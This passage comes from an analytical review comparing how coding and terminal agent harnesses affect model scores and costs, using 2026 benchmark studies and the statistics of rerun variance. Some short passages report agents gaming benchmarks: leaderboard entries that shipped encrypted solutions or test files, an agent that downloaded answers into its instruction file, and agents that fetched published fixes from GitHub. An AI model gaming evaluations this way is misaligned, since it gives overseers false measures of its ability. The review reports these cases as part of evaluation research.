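Public leaderboards seem to offer much broader evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores across four harnesses span 15 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 4 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a 22-point gap between two harnesses. Gaps of 15 or 22 points are harder to dismiss as noise than those between neighbouring entries, which are usually too close to tell apart statistically.

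In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6 that show an even wider spread. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 81.8% in ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ForgeCode score from its public code, but the model scored 75.3% in the next-best hand-built harness, still 17 points above its score in Claude Code.

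These spreads are weak evidence because the teams choose what to submit. A team can try many versions of its harness on the public tasks and submit only the best, and teams have little reason to publish a harness that made a model worse. A high score may therefore mean that a team adapted its harness to these 89 tasks, not that the harness would do better on others. Claude Code, by contrast, is a general product that its users also run on quite different work. Entries can also differ in reasoning effort, software version and date.

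Some entries also benefited from leaked answers. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes an agent whose program contained encrypted solutions and a submission that uploaded the test files along with the agent. In another case, an agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its instruction file. The Terminal-Bench team removed the first two entries and rescored the affected attempts in the third.

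Time limits may also explain large gaps. Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, but a larger budget closed the gap.

### Controlled comparisons of many harnesses

Running every model in every harness avoids the problem of teams choosing their entries. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and seven harnesses. Its 274 general tasks involve files, records, code and databases, and are closer to office and software work than to Terminal-Bench. The score gives credit for each completed part, while "full credit" requires every part to pass. Each model-harness pair attempted each task once.

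The gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models, but 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that the Goose harness doesn't provide, while other models read files through the shell. In this case, an unsuitable harness prevented a model from using an ability it had.

Harnesses can differ more in full-credit rates, which are more like terminal pass rates, than in average scores. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 22.3% of tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode, which also cost 13% less per task. The difference in pass rate accounts for about 77% of the difference in cost per solved task, so this is one of the clearer results in favour of the capability view.

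Other pairings show the opposite pattern. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but earned full credit on fewer tasks (24.8% versus 31.0%). Spending accounts for about 83% of that difference.

The Harness-Bench scores also allow a version of the test that Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed. Without the two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the remaining eight are fairly similar in strength. Among these eight, the standard deviation of a model's scores across harnesses is typically about 2.2 points, while the standard deviation across models using the same harness is about 2.3 points. So for these models, the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model.

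That result depends partly on Nanobot, the weakest harness overall. Without it, the typical variation across harnesses falls to 1.8 points, while the variation across models stays at 2.3. Chance contributes to both figures, since each model-harness combination had only one run. The results suggest a larger role for harnesses than SWE-Bench Pro V2 did, but they don't support the claim that harnesses matter more than models.

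To estimate how much a buyer could gain from these differences, Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on the rest. This raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using the same harness for every model. The gain is much smaller than the 13.5-point gap for GLM-5.3, partly because a good shared harness avoids the worst pairings.

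Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports accuracy and cost for models in more than one harness. In some cases, switching from a general harness to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this with progress in AI models, which they estimate cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year.

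Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in scores, adjusted for the number of factors. Adding the harness improved the explanation more than adding the model did. The dataset includes 18 models, and its benchmarks cover areas such as software repair, scientific coding and web browsing, but it does not include Terminal-Bench.

These comparisons are limited because most use the same baseline, HAL's generalist harness. In this harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. If many models work poorly this way, almost any specialised harness will look good by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the baseline and that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

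The largest gaps that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite come from a small version of SWE-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These gaps too show that a poor harness can waste much of a model's ability, but they are weaker evidence that an elaborate harness improves on a competent simple one. The hundredfold cost saving came at equal accuracy, so it supports the "mostly cost" view at least as well as the capability view.

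### Automated searches for better harnesses

Several research groups in 2026 tried to improve harnesses automatically. Typically, an agent reads records of failed attempts, edits the harness, tests the new version and repeats. If this process finds generally better ways of working, the gains should carry over to tasks it never used.

Many of the terminal studies don't test whether a harness's gains carry over to tasks that weren't used to find it. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their best harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a strong harness they started from. With Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next-best reported harness. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) also uses all 89 tasks for both purposes. Both papers say they do this because the benchmark is small and expensive, and setting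 tasks aside would leave too little information for the search.

But a search over many harnesses can produce a good score by luck. Suppose a search tries 60 equally good harnesses whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the true value. Running the winner again removes this bias, but not any gain from adapting the harness to those particular tasks.

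Holding out tasks for testing can leave a small test set. *MemoHarness* (2026) holds out 18 of the 89 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 5.6 percentage points. *HarnessFlow* (2026) avoids this problem by using larger benchmarks, including 200 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't cover Terminal-Bench.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports the most direct test on terminal tasks. In it, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a search method that had earlier raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They switched off the part that imports harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a harness, and tested it on the remaining 34.

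The table compares their results with those from StateM and Self-Harness. AHE's gain on tuning tasks comes from a separate search that used all 89 tasks.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | Gain on tuning tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | average of three models | 2.1 points | 0.0 points |
| StateM | BusinessBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.6 points | 0.6 to 1.3 points |
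| Self-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 7.0 points | 21.4 points |
| Self-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.9 points | 14.3 points |
| Self-Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 9.3 points | 14.2 points |

With AHE, Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points on the held-out tasks, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search had mostly learned shortcuts for particular tasks. That may be right, but a test with 34 tasks and two attempts at each could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

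They also compared the search with a much simpler way to use the same number of attempts. An agent with only a shell tried each task five times, and the model then chose the attempt that looked best. This averaged 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved harness and 68.2% for a single attempt in the original harness. A harness search is paid for only once, whereas repeated attempts add to the cost of every task, but this search hadn't produced a harness worth reusing.

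The difference was larger when the tests picked out a successful attempt. GPT-5.4 in the shell-only harness passed 75.9% of single attempts but solved 87.1% of tasks at least once in five attempts. Much of what looks like a limit of a simple harness is therefore unreliability, and a harness that raises the pass rate by ten points may not increase the number of tasks the model can solve given several attempts.

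The Self-Harness results are much more favourable to the capability view. The edits were mostly simple instructions to create the required output early, avoid repeating a failed command unchanged, and change approach after 50 tool calls. Rules like these could plausibly help on many tasks, and all three models improved on tasks whose records the search did not use.

But the held-out tasks weren't an independent test, because the search kept an edit only if it didn't lower the score on them. Lucky results there therefore helped decide which edits it kept. There were also only 21 of these tasks, with two attempts each. That may explain why two models gained more on the held-out tasks than on the tasks used to find their weaknesses. The starting harness was minimal and the models were well below the frontier, which left more mistakes for the harness to prevent.

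A stricter study found smaller gains for stronger models. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) developed a harness called Life-Harness by watching a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fail on training tasks. The harness explains the environment's rules, blocks actions that are certain to fail and steps in when the agent repeats itself. They then tested it, unchanged, on unseen tasks, mostly outside terminal work, such as customer service and online shopping.

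Life-Harness helped in 132 of 144 combinations of other open models and environments. Frontier models improved too, by an average of 2.8 points for GPT-5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is better evidence of a general harness effect than any of the terminal searches, because the harness was tested on both new tasks and new models. It also suggests the benefit for strong models is a few points rather than ten or twenty.

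Lee and colleagues also found gains outside terminal work. Their search produced a text-classification harness that averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best existing harness. On 200 unseen olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that retrieved similar solved problems improved five models by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval. Most of that gain came from retrieval itself, since a standard retrieval method was only 1.3 points behind.

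Wang and colleagues suggest that terminal tasks may offer less room for improvement because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the model can solve. They found much larger effects in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, letting the agent revise its harness as it played raised Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The score rewards efficient play as well as completing levels. In some games, the agents succeeded after adding tools to compare successive images or track routes. In a terminal, a model can write such tools even in a minimal harness.

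## The case that it depends on the pairing, and whether native assistants have an advantage

A third view is that a harness's effect depends on the model it is paired with. AI companies train models partly by having them work inside a harness, often the company's own, so a model may come to rely on that harness's tools and conventions. If so, whether harnesses change cost more than capability needs a separate answer for each pairing of model and harness.

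People often infer that a native assistant must be the best harness for its maker's models. But a native assistant that beats a neutral harness may just be a better harness for every model. To show that it suits one model in particular, we need at least two models and two harnesses:

pairing effect = (A in harness 1 − A in harness 2) − (B in harness 1 − B in harness 2)

The pairing effect is the difference between how much harness 1 changes model A's score and how much it changes model B's. If harness 1 adds five points to both models, the pairing effect is zero, but if it adds five points to A and takes five from B, the effect is ten points. Most tests of native assistants measure only the change in one model's score.

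The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results described earlier separate the effect a harness has across models from the effect that depends on which model it is paired with. Both contributed to the variation in outcomes, and the pairing accounted for slightly more of it.

### How a model learns a harness

In one common training method, a developer has a model attempt many tasks in some harness, keeps the records of successful attempts, and trains another model to produce each next action in those records. The second model learns general skills, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, but also the harness's tool names, command format and usual order of work. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to high scores, can have the same effect if all the attempts take place in one harness.

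Such a model should waste fewer turns on malformed commands in its home harness. In another harness, it may call tools that don't exist, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose.

Companies also adapt the harness to the model. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report, describes training a model to lead a team of agents in DeepSeek's own harness. The training rewarded the model for completing the task and for delegating work, and penalised it for slow coordination. A model can use that skill only in a harness that lets it start and message other agents.

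### Fine-tuned models outside their training harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that other groups had fine-tuned for software work, along with the base models they were tuned from. They used SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 code repairs. To run open models in Claude Code, they wrote software that translates messages between the harness and the model.

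The table gives pass rates for the two models whose developers used records from OpenHands, each next to its base model.

| Harness | Qwen3-30B (base) | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 23.2% | 44.2% |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 37.6% |

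The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. But its base model also scored 11 points lower there, so the training accounts for about 18 points of the gap. Training still improved the model in mini-SWE-agent, but by 6 points, compared with 24 in OpenHands, so most of its benefit didn't carry over.

SWE-Lego shows the opposite pattern. Its training added 30 points in mini-SWE-agent and 24 in OpenHands. In OpenCode, however, it scored below its base model, the only such case among the sixteen combinations of fine-tuned model and harness. OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. This pairing effect is severe, but translating between the two formats could probably remove much of it.

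The size of the home advantage is also uncertain. The OpenHands scores of the fine-tuned models come from published results, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other harnesses themselves, so some of the gap may come from differences in setup.

Training a model on several formats doesn't necessarily make it perform equally well in every harness. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 was trained this way and scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

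Thangarajah and colleagues think the main cause is planning, including habits like how finely a model divides the work and when it stops exploring. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plans for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which raised Qwen's pass rate in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet, the stronger model, could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing a plan. The gain may come from what it learned about the bug, so the result is weak evidence about planning habits.

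They then trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts recorded in Claude Code. Without a separate planning step, its pass rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They interpret this as a planning skill that transfers between harnesses. We would also expect this pattern if training in one harness mainly helped the model in that harness, and with 500 tasks a gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

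### One strong model in eight configurations

These fine-tuned models are far smaller than frontier models and were tested on code repair. For terminal tasks, the best evidence comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which tests a much stronger open model in eight harness configurations. DeepSeek kept the model, its settings and the tasks the same, and ran each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times. DeepSWE is a separate benchmark of software engineering tasks.

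| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Code | 88.0% | 69.8% |
| Pi | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 85.8% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 85.8% | 67.6% |
| OpenCode | 85.0% | 65.5% |
| Codex | 84.1% | 65.6% |

The model's native harness has no clear advantage here. Its Minimal mode matches mini-SWE-agent on terminal tasks and scores slightly below it on DeepSWE, while its two fuller modes score below Claude Code on terminal tasks. For this model, whether the harness is minimal seems to matter more than whether it is native.

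Scores on Terminal-Bench span 6.5 points across the harnesses. Changing only the model's reasoning effort, from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek's scale, moved the score by 8.2 points in the Minimal mode. A comparison that lets effort vary between harnesses could therefore produce a 6.5-point gap even if the harness had no effect.

DeepSeek trained the model on many tool formats to avoid overfitting to one harness, and it attributes the model's stability to this. That is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't train a version without this variety, so we can't tell how much it helped. The Nex-N1 result suggests that variety alone isn't always enough.

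### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, faced the objection that its own harnesses were holding models back. In February 2026 it compared those harnesses with native assistants. It measured time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes about half the time.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several subagents propose actions, and raters choose among them.

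METR estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, redrawing random samples from the results many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, regardless of harness. Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

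METR lists several reasons for caution:

- GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.
- METR's versions of the native assistants were "still rough around the edges", and prompts against giving up early might have helped moderately.
- Some requests to the models timed out, though METR doesn't expect this to have mattered much.

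The native assistants also seemed to perform worse because they were working without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Developers mostly use these assistants interactively, so in a case like this they could tell the model to try again.

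METR's preliminary results also showed Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe, so METR compared each native assistant with whichever METR harness suited the model better. This makes the test harder for the native assistants. The difference between the two models is also some evidence for the pairing view.

### Arjmandi's private tasks

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared native and neutral harnesses on tasks that models are unlikely to have seen in training, taken from private code repositories and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The native harnesses were Anthropic's and OpenAI's software kits for building agents, and the neutral one was deepagents, which works with models from several companies.

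Arjmandi selected 80 tasks from a pool of 256 after a trial run. They were all 24 on which the two native agents had disagreed, 28 that both had solved, and 28 that both had failed. Each model attempted each task twice in each harness.

| Model | Native | Neutral | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

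The intervals include a native advantage of around seven points with either model, and a disadvantage of four to ten points. The study therefore rules out only large average effects on the selected tasks.

For Opus 4.8, the average difference between harnesses is small because two opposite differences nearly cancel. The native harness scored lower than the neutral one on the 61 repository tasks (37.7% versus 46.7%) but higher on the 19 contest tasks (84.2% versus 60.5%). When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels, a reversal this large appeared only about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the contest gap is nine attempts out of 38. GPT-5.5 showed no reversal. It solved every contest task in both harnesses, and its repository scores were about the same in each.

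If the reversal is real, a buyer would need to know the type of work as well as the pairing of model and harness.

The harnesses differed more clearly in how often the agent finished. Opus 4.8 hit the twenty-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents, but only once in the native harness. Across the study, which also included two other models in deepagents, 81 graded attempts hit the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch. The pass rate counts those 22 as successes, although a user would have seen the agent still working.

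Arjmandi had to correct the study's cost figures. The August 2026 version put the neutral harness's cost per solved task at 2.6 and 1.8 times the native cost for the two models, but the tracking software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. Anthropic's kit leaves cached tokens out of its input count, so the software added them. It also added them for deepagents, whose count already included them, so an input of 1,000 tokens, 950 of them cached, was recorded as 1,950.

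The September correction puts the ratio at 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8, depending on the prices used, and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the recalculated costs are within 4% of the amount deducted from the OpenAI account. On the cost-share scale, spending accounts for about 93% of the difference between the harnesses, so this pairing supports the "mostly cost" view.

The Opus 4.8 figure is much less certain. The Anthropic account's balance fell by $288 more than the recorded usage explains, probably because 58 attempts ended without a usage record. If one harness spent all of that money, the ratio could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 2.3, depending on which one it was, so we don't know which harness was cheaper. Native assistants don't reliably save money elsewhere either. On TerminalWorld, all three cost more per solved task than Terminus 2 did with the same model.

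### Native and neutral entries on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard gives native assistants more support. In mid-2026 it had six models with entries in both their maker's assistant and Terminus 2.

| Model | Native assistant | Native score | Terminus 2 score | Native lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
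| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a stated margin of two to three points. The native and neutral ranges overlap for every model except GPT-5.5, which scores higher with its native assistant, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scores higher with the neutral one. Still, all four Anthropic and OpenAI models score higher with their native assistants, which would be somewhat surprising if native assistants made no difference.

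Scores for older models show the same pattern, with some very large gaps. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, it compared pairings on both versions. The native leads below are calculated from the scores listed by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark.

| Model | Native lead on version 2.0 | Native lead on version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +20.0 | +29.2 |
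| GPT-5.4 | +20.9 | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | +8.6 | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.9 | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.9 | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.7 | −3.6 |

The average lead rose from about 6 points to 11, and the native assistant went from behind to ahead for two models. Some of the repaired tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests, and others had resource limits too tight for a valid solution. Faults in the tasks may therefore explain part of the apparent poor fit between Claude Code and Opus 4.6.

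Training in Codex probably does not explain the biggest leads, since a larger time budget closes the gap for OpenAI models. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for coding agents, also has a much smaller native lead than the general-purpose GPT-5.4, which is further evidence against that explanation.

Vals AI's results, given in the first section, reverse the native lead for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's attempts averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds in Codex and 7 minutes 7 seconds in Terminus 2. Such short attempts suggest that GPT-5.5 used less reasoning effort or stopped early in Codex, rather than running out of time. Epoch AI's warning that evaluators can't always control effort in these tools applies here.

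A rough version of the two-model test is possible with Codex and mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 6.2 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both. It got 83.4% in Codex on the official leaderboard and, according to R&D World, about 83% in Anthropic's mini-SWE-agent run. That implies a pairing effect of six or seven points in favour of GPT-5.5 in Codex. But three different organisations produced these scores, so differences in settings could account for much of the effect.

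For the newest models, there are hardly any matched entries. Snorkel AI's later copy of the 2.1 leaderboard has GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in Codex CLI, with no neutral entry. Vals AI measured it at 87.3% in Terminus 2. The same cross-check is possible for three other recent models, with these results:

| Model | Native score, official leaderboard | Terminus 2 score, Vals AI | Native lead |
|---|---|---|---|
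| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 87.3% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 77.5% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 79.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 74.5% | +0.1 |

None of the four shows a meaningful native advantage. Comparing scores from two organisations is risky, but their Terminus 2 results for the four older Anthropic and OpenAI models are within three points of each other. The native lead may have shrunk as models improved, or the settings may happen to cancel it out.

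Later versions of the benchmark can't resolve this because, as of October 2026, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists each model in only one harness. Claude Opus 5.5 (64.8%) runs in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) in Codex. GLM-5.3 also runs in Claude Code, which isn't its maker's harness. If native assistants do have an advantage, only some of the models in this ranking benefit from it.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

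*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered the prediction that a stronger model would adapt more easily to an unfamiliar harness. GAIA tests general assistants, not terminal use, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a version that writes a complete plan before acting. None of the harnesses was a native assistant, so the study tests whether results depend on the harness when no model has a native advantage. It used 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three planned attempts at each.

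The prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

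A model's family seemed to matter more than its strength. On the harder questions, the team of planner, actor and rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the three Anthropic models. The gains were about 6 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 with GPT-5.5, both too small to distinguish from zero.

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 falls to 14 if the faulty attempts count as failures. The ReAct harness also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked the text editor that the other two harnesses had. Those two shared the same tools and had similar estimated effects on Opus 4.7, so the tools may explain much of its gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, contrary to the registered plan. Developers usually leave it on when they run such models on difficult terminal tasks, and Opus 4.7 might depend less on a harness's planner when it can reason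 at length before acting.

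## Are harness differences larger than rerun differences?

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 code repairs in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and the three pass rates were within 0.2 points of each other. When they repeated the runs with nothing changed, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant, so the second run alone would have suggested a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

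One run per harness can't show that the harness caused a difference, because running the same harness twice also produces differences. A comparison needs reruns to show how large those differences are.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences can still change the choice. These differences depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

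*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. It tested three open models in two research harnesses at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores were no steadier at temperature 0.

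In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens while reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework, and then their wording diverged slightly. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. A small early difference can change the rest of an attempt because each new token depends on all the earlier text.

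The same data contain harness differences far larger than this noise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, while Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% in nano-agent and 23.9% in R2E-Gym. Averages over ten runs have standard errors of about half a point, so both gaps are too large to be due to chance. But nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per attempt and R2E-Gym only 100, which may explain part of Devstral-2's higher score in nano-agent.

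### How many outcomes change

A pass rate can stay the same between runs even when the outcomes of many tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on each of two runs with the same setup, but the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changed between runs, was 17.3%.

Flip rates depend on the model and the tasks, since a task that a model always or never solves can't flip. *WatchPoint* (2026) found rates of 11.5% and 12.7% on web development at temperature 0. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model had mixed results on only 35 of 128 tasks over eight runs, so its total barely changed. By contrast, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found that 23% to 51% of tasks had both zero and positive scores across three identical runs.

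Liu and Han used flip rates to compare harness changes with reruns. They ran seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, in all three harnesses. They used two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first contained the 45 hardest tasks, which should each take a person at least an hour, and the second contained 447 others, of which they could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. They reran every model in at least one harness and five models in all three.

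The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs because a harness with better web tools might have seemed more capable just because it made the answers easier to find.

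On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for reruns, 13% for harness changes and 26% for model changes. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reruns flipped 6.3% to 7.6% of outcomes and harness changes flipped 6.9% to 7.8%.

A little algebra shows what equal flip rates can rule out. Suppose a task's chance of success is p in one harness and q in the other. Two runs in different harnesses disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and two runs in the same harness disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Averaging over tasks and subtracting gives

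flip rate for a harness change − average flip rate for a rerun = average of (p − q)²

If a harness raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task, the flip rate would rise by only one point. But if it turned 5% of tasks from certain failures into certain successes, the flip rate would rise by five points. So equal flip rates are fairly good evidence that the harness doesn't make many new tasks solvable, but weak evidence against a modest improvement across all tasks. Flip rates are also imprecise on the hard set, where two runs typically disagree on only about six tasks.

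Liu and Han also checked whether each harness could reliably solve some tasks that the others could not. If so, it should outperform them on the same tasks in both runs. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, only one harness of a pair solved a given task in each run. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven. This is consistent with chance, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a few tasks that only one harness can solve.

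### How large a difference a test can detect

The flip rate also determines how precise a comparison is. Suppose two harnesses each attempt the same n tasks once. The first harness alone passes b tasks, and the second alone passes c. Then

difference in pass rate: d = (b − c) / n

flip rate: f = (b + c) / n

Each task contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, depending on which harness passed it. The variance of these contributions is f − d², so

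standard error of the difference = √((f − d²) / n) ≈ √(f / n)

The approximation works because d² is usually tiny. For a five-point difference, it is 0.0025, compared with a flip rate of 0.13. The formula is the paired standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, rewritten in terms of the flip rate. Pairing lowers the standard error by removing the variation in task difficulty. With 200 tasks and pass rates near 60%, the standard error is 4.9 points if the two runs are treated as unrelated samples, but 2.5 points if they are paired and the flip rate is 13%.

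By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to detect a real difference four times in five, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(f / n)

The table applies this to one run in each harness at a 13% flip rate.

| Number of tasks | Test set of that size | Standard error | Detectable difference |
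|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | Liu and Han's larger set | 1.7 points | about 5 points |
| 200 | TerminalWorld's hand-checked subset | 2.5 points | about 7 points |
| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 3.8 points | about 11 points |

Developers publish scores from single runs on sets this small. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model, gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from one attempt at each of the 89 tasks. If another harness were truly five points better for that model, one run with that harness would probably not be enough to detect the difference.

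The formula doesn't work for very small task sets. For 45 tasks it gives 15 points, but at a 13% flip rate the difference can't exceed 13 points even if every flip favours the same harness. An exact test, which treats each flip as a coin toss, can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six flips. The two-sided probability that all flips go the same way is about 6% for five flips and about 3% for six.

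Liu and Han calculate that at a 14% flip rate, a comparison needs at least 55 tasks to detect a difference 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, a comparison would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A very large harness effect would still be visible because it would raise the flip rate.

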